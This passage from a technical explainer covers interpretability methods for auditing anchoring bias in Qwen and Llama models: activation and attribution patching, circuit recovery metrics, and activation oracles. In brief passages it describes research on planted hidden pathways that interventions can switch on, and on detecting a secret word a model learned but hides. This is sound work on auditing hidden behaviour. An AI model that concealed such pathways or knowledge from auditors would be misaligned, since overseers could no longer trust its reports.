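Ten questions is also a very small sample. Even if all ten had shown the same pattern, up to 26% of the model's anchored questions could lack it, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the four questions with irrelevant numbers, the figure is 53%. All ten questions were tested on one model, and they included none where the anchor did not shift its answer, so there was no comparison group.

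Huang and colleagues' attempt to reduce anchoring with DoLa gives a rough check. This decoding method contrasts an early layer's predictions with the final layer's, which should help if the bias sits in the early layers. In the same Llama model, the share of anchored questions was 34.7% without DoLa and 37.5% or 38.5% with it, depending on which early layers it used. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 40.0% without it and 40.0% or 38.0% with it. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that in one Llama model the anchor's own position has mostly stopped mattering by the middle layers.

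### Estimating many patches at once

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Qwen2.5-32B has 2,560 attention heads, so testing them all on 400 pairs of prompts would take about a million restored runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. If $a$ is a component's activation and $a'$ its replacement, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ measures how fast the score changes as each activation changes. One backward pass, the method used to get gradients during training, computes it for every component.

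The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate up to the new value. Suppose an activation in the flat model carries the guess, the listing price is 400, and the patch changes the guess from 380 to 600. The valuation rises by 0.40 per unit at first, so the method predicts an increase of 0.40 × 220 = 88, but the true increase is 8 because the rule discards a guess of 600. If the patch goes from 600 to 380 instead, the gradient at the start is zero, so the method misses the effect entirely.

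*AtP* (2024) describes similar misses in real models. An attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one position has a gradient near zero, even though a large change could redirect that attention. Positive and negative effects can also cancel. *AtP* recommends using the quick estimate to pick out the important components, then patching random groups of the rest to see how much the estimate missed.

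Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patched component. They add a second-order term:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score. If the score is the square of one activation and the patch changes that activation from 1 to 3, the gradient at 1 is 2, so the first estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The correction adds 4, giving the true change of 8. Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction relative to the first estimate as a warning sign. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

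This warning would not catch the flat rule's cut-off. The rule is a straight line on each side of the cut-off, so the second derivative at 380 is zero and the estimate of 88 looks reliable. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over many steps between the two values, gives a better but still wrong estimate of 48. It captures the increase up to a guess of 500 but misses the drop of 40 just beyond 500. An auditor should confirm the most important estimates with real patches.

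### From components to connections

A component can matter only because of what it sends to one later component, but patching it changes what it sends to all of them. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains how to isolate one connection by replacing only what component A passes to component B. This measures A's direct effect on B, excluding effects that pass through other components. Edge attribution patching estimates this direct effect for all connections at once.

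The auditor can then rank the connections, keep the top few per cent as a candidate circuit, and test how much of the behaviour they reproduce. In a test for anchoring, the model reads a control prompt without the anchor. The connections in the circuit $C$ keep their normal activations, and all the others receive activations from the anchored run. Circuit recovery is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

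where $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, for which everything comes from the anchored run. If the score is 3 for the control, 1 for the anchored run and 2.5 with the circuit, recovery is 1.5/2 = 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit overshoots.

Recovery depends on how many connections the circuit keeps, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, plots recovery against the share of connections kept. One summary measure is the area under this curve. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which also penalises recovery above 1. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the second measure may be more useful for explaining how a model produces a behaviour, including an undesirable one.

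### Anchoring circuits in Qwen and Llama

In June 2026, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman applied these methods to anchoring in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and gave each nine possible answers: the true value, a low anchor, a high anchor and six values in between. For a question with a true answer of 27 days, the anchors were 15 and 49. The model had to reply with a letter. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor, and the control replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. To find the circuits, they put the answers to each question in four orders, giving 400 prompt pairs per anchor.

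The experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the area under the recovery curve for the four models and both anchors.

| What the method ranks | One gradient | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.36–0.67 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Connections | 0.84–0.96 | 0.92–0.97 |

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman conclude that connections between components explain anchoring better than isolated "biased" components do. But earlier work found the same advantage for connections on other tasks, so the result may reflect the methods more than anchoring itself. Connections are smaller units than components, so a circuit can include the useful part of a component's output without the rest.

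Large circuits take up most of the curve, so an area of 0.97 also doesn't mean that a small circuit recovers 97% of the effect. A method that recovered nothing with 5% of the connections and everything from 10% on would still score 0.925. Random sets of connections scored 0.25 to 0.33, but a method that recovers nothing with up to half of the connections would score 0.25, because the calculation draws a straight line from there to full recovery at 100%.

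The important connections started mostly in the middle and later layers in the Qwen family but earlier in the Llama family, with a sharp drop after the middle. Within each model, the profiles for low and high anchors were almost identical (correlations above 0.99). The Llama result fits Huang and colleagues' findings, but the Qwen result is a reason not to call anchoring shallow in general.

Most of the top 5% of connections ran between attention heads. In Qwen, however, about 30% of these top connections linked attention to feed-forward modules, although such links make up less than 5% of all connections in the model. A search restricted to attention heads would therefore miss part of the route.

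### Low anchors, high anchors and further training

The circuits for low and high anchors, each containing 5% of a model's connections, shared 66 to 71% of those connections, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 5%. The circuits of a model's base and instruction-tuned versions shared 64 to 66%. The researchers then tested whether one circuit could replace another. The table shows recovery with 5% of the connections, where 1 is ideal.

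| Model and anchor tested | Its own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
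| Llama base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

In the base models, a circuit found with one anchor worked about equally well for the other. The tuned models were less consistent at this size, although the area under the whole curve was at least 0.93 for every model. Before calculating these areas, the researchers capped recovery values at 1, which hides overshoots such as 1.743.

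The two circuits may also share connections for a simpler reason than a common route for anchoring. Both were found by comparing a number with a string of Xs, so connections that respond to any number could appear in both. Comparing the low-anchor prompt directly with the high-anchor one would remove those connections.

The weakest transfer was between versions of the same model. On low anchors, recovery in the base Qwen model fell from 0.917 with its own circuit to 0.291 with the tuned model's circuit. Auditors more often need to transfer a circuit from an earlier version to a later one, because the developer trains the model further after the audit. Using the base model's circuit in the tuned model reduced Llama's recovery on low anchors from 0.408 to 0.166. For Qwen, it produced a recovery of 1.863, about as far from the target of 1 as Llama's 0.166. An auditor who had planned to monitor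 or weaken the circuit's connections would have to locate them again after the further training.

Some of this instability may not come from the training. The tuned Llama model's own circuit for low anchors recovered only 0.408, while its circuit for high anchors recovered 0.807 on the same prompts. If a model's own circuit can do so much worse than a borrowed one, the ranking itself must be imprecise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), circuits that the same procedure found on resampled data had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The same index was 0.47 to 0.49 between base and tuned models, and 0.49 to 0.55 between low and high anchors. The comparison is rough because Méloux and colleagues studied other tasks and models. Finding the circuit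 separately on two halves of the questions would show how much it varies without further training.

### What the multiple-choice format changes

Every answer in this format is a single token, so the logit difference is easy to calculate. But the anchor appears both in the slot-machine sentence and among the answers. A model could favour "49" because it matches the number in that sentence, even if the model's estimate has not moved. An auditor could test this by offering 47 and 51 instead of 49. If the answers still shifted upward, exact matching could not be the whole explanation.

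The number of options can reverse the effect. When the tuned Qwen model had only two options, the low anchor raised its expected answer by 10.5% of the range and the high anchor lowered it by 42.1%. With three options, the high anchor still lowered it by 12.0%. The results became more stable once there were about five to seven options, so the main experiment used nine. It is unclear which of these sets of options, if any, resembles a free estimate.

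The table shows how the models behaved with nine options. Each shift is a share of the range between the lowest and highest options. The correlations measure how well changes in the logit difference tracked the shifts across questions.

| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Correlation, low / high | Both shifts toward the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | −0.112 | +0.134 | 0.47 / 0.73 | 93% |
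| Qwen tuned | −0.141 | +0.202 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 66% |
| Llama base | −0.035 | +0.042 | 0.33 / 0.75 | 85% |
| Llama tuned | −0.063 | +0.023 | 0.34 / 0.18 | 58% |

The anchors are also the lowest and highest options, so subtracting the first shift from the second gives an approximate anchoring index based on expected values. The index is about 0.25 and 0.34 for the Qwen models but only 0.08 and 0.09 for the Llama models, so the Llama circuits explain a small effect.

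A circuit can recover nearly all of the logit difference and still leave most of the variation in anchoring unexplained. The logit difference compares only two of the nine answers that determine the expected value. For the tuned Llama model with high anchors, the change in logit difference correlates only weakly (0.18) with the shift in expected value.

When the model can answer with any number, an auditor could score a list of candidate numbers, as Valencia-Clavijo did for the wheel question. The auditor could then measure the effect of patching on the expected answer, which is the probability-weighted average of the candidates, instead of on the logit difference. This works with both activation and attribution patching, though it is slower when numerals have several tokens.

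### Unnatural activations and changes in wording

Patching can create combinations of activations that never occur when the model processes a real prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common methods do this, even when the interventions have the expected effect on the output. The patched model may then reach the expected answer by a route it doesn't normally use.

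Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four models. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, but some interventions switched them on. On a task about "he" and "she", the obvious safeguard of measuring how far patched activations are from natural ones was worse than guessing at identifying the successes that depended on a hidden pathway.

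It is less clear how often this happens in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen detected unusual activity behind at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found it behind about 30% of successes on one task, but only with a method that ruled out the most natural changes and then searched for an effective one. Their test can also miss activations that are normal individually but unnatural in combination. Swapping one number for another of the same length is probably less risky than adding noise. But a circuit test still combines activations from two different runs, and a recovery of 1.863 may mean that the combination behaves like neither.

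A circuit can also be specific to the wording of the prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, gave GPT-2 the same grammar task in several sentence patterns. The patterns fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group had almost no overlap with those from the other. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap, about 0.80, when they paraphrased prompts. This may be partly because Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues found one for each set of prompts. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman introduced every anchor with the same kind of slot-machine sentence, so their circuits may not apply when a user says "My guess is 380".

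### Searching without a named suspect

All these experiments require researchers to suspect a particular number in advance, because they need a second prompt in which that number is changed or missing. If a conversation contained a dozen numbers, an auditor would have to build a dozen such contrasts, and could still miss a reference point the model learned in training. Several newer tools start from the activations instead.

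Sparse autoencoders represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, so an auditor could search those active before a valuation for one that represents a price suggested by the user. An attribution graph then estimates how the features influence one another and the answer. However, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) warns that the features most closely associated with a behaviour may not be the ones with the largest effect when researchers edit them.

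Other tools describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one module to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. An auditor using the autoencoder doesn't have to ask about a particular number. Its descriptions are also easier to read than the complex output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, a reason Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives for developing the method.

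Little or no published work seems to have tried these tools on numerical estimates that depend on an anchor. The nearest evidence comes from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026), which had oracles identify a secret word that a model had learned in training but didn't reveal in its output. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, the most reliable measure of confidence was the oracle's score for each one. When the oracle answered freely, it was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. Numbers in a conversation are easy to list, so an auditor could have an oracle score each of them as a possible basis for the valuation.

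An oracle might report a number merely because the activations contain it, a problem probes share. The flat rule can test for this because it uses a guess of 380 but discards one of 600. If the oracle reports the guess as a basis for the valuation in both cases, it is only detecting that the guess is present.

Attribution patching can also screen all the numbers in a prompt at once. The auditor writes a second prompt with every number slightly changed, then uses one backward pass from the expected answer to estimate the effect of each change separately. If each number in the flat example rises by 10, the estimates should be +4 for the guess and +1 each for the listing price and the earlier valuation. The estimates would be rougher in a real model, because the embeddings of two nearby numbers can be far apart, so the auditor should confirm the largest effects by changing those numbers one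 at a time. The auditor should also check some numbers with an estimate of zero this way. A guess of 600, for example, would have an estimate of zero, but lowering it to 450 would raise the valuation from 350 to 370.
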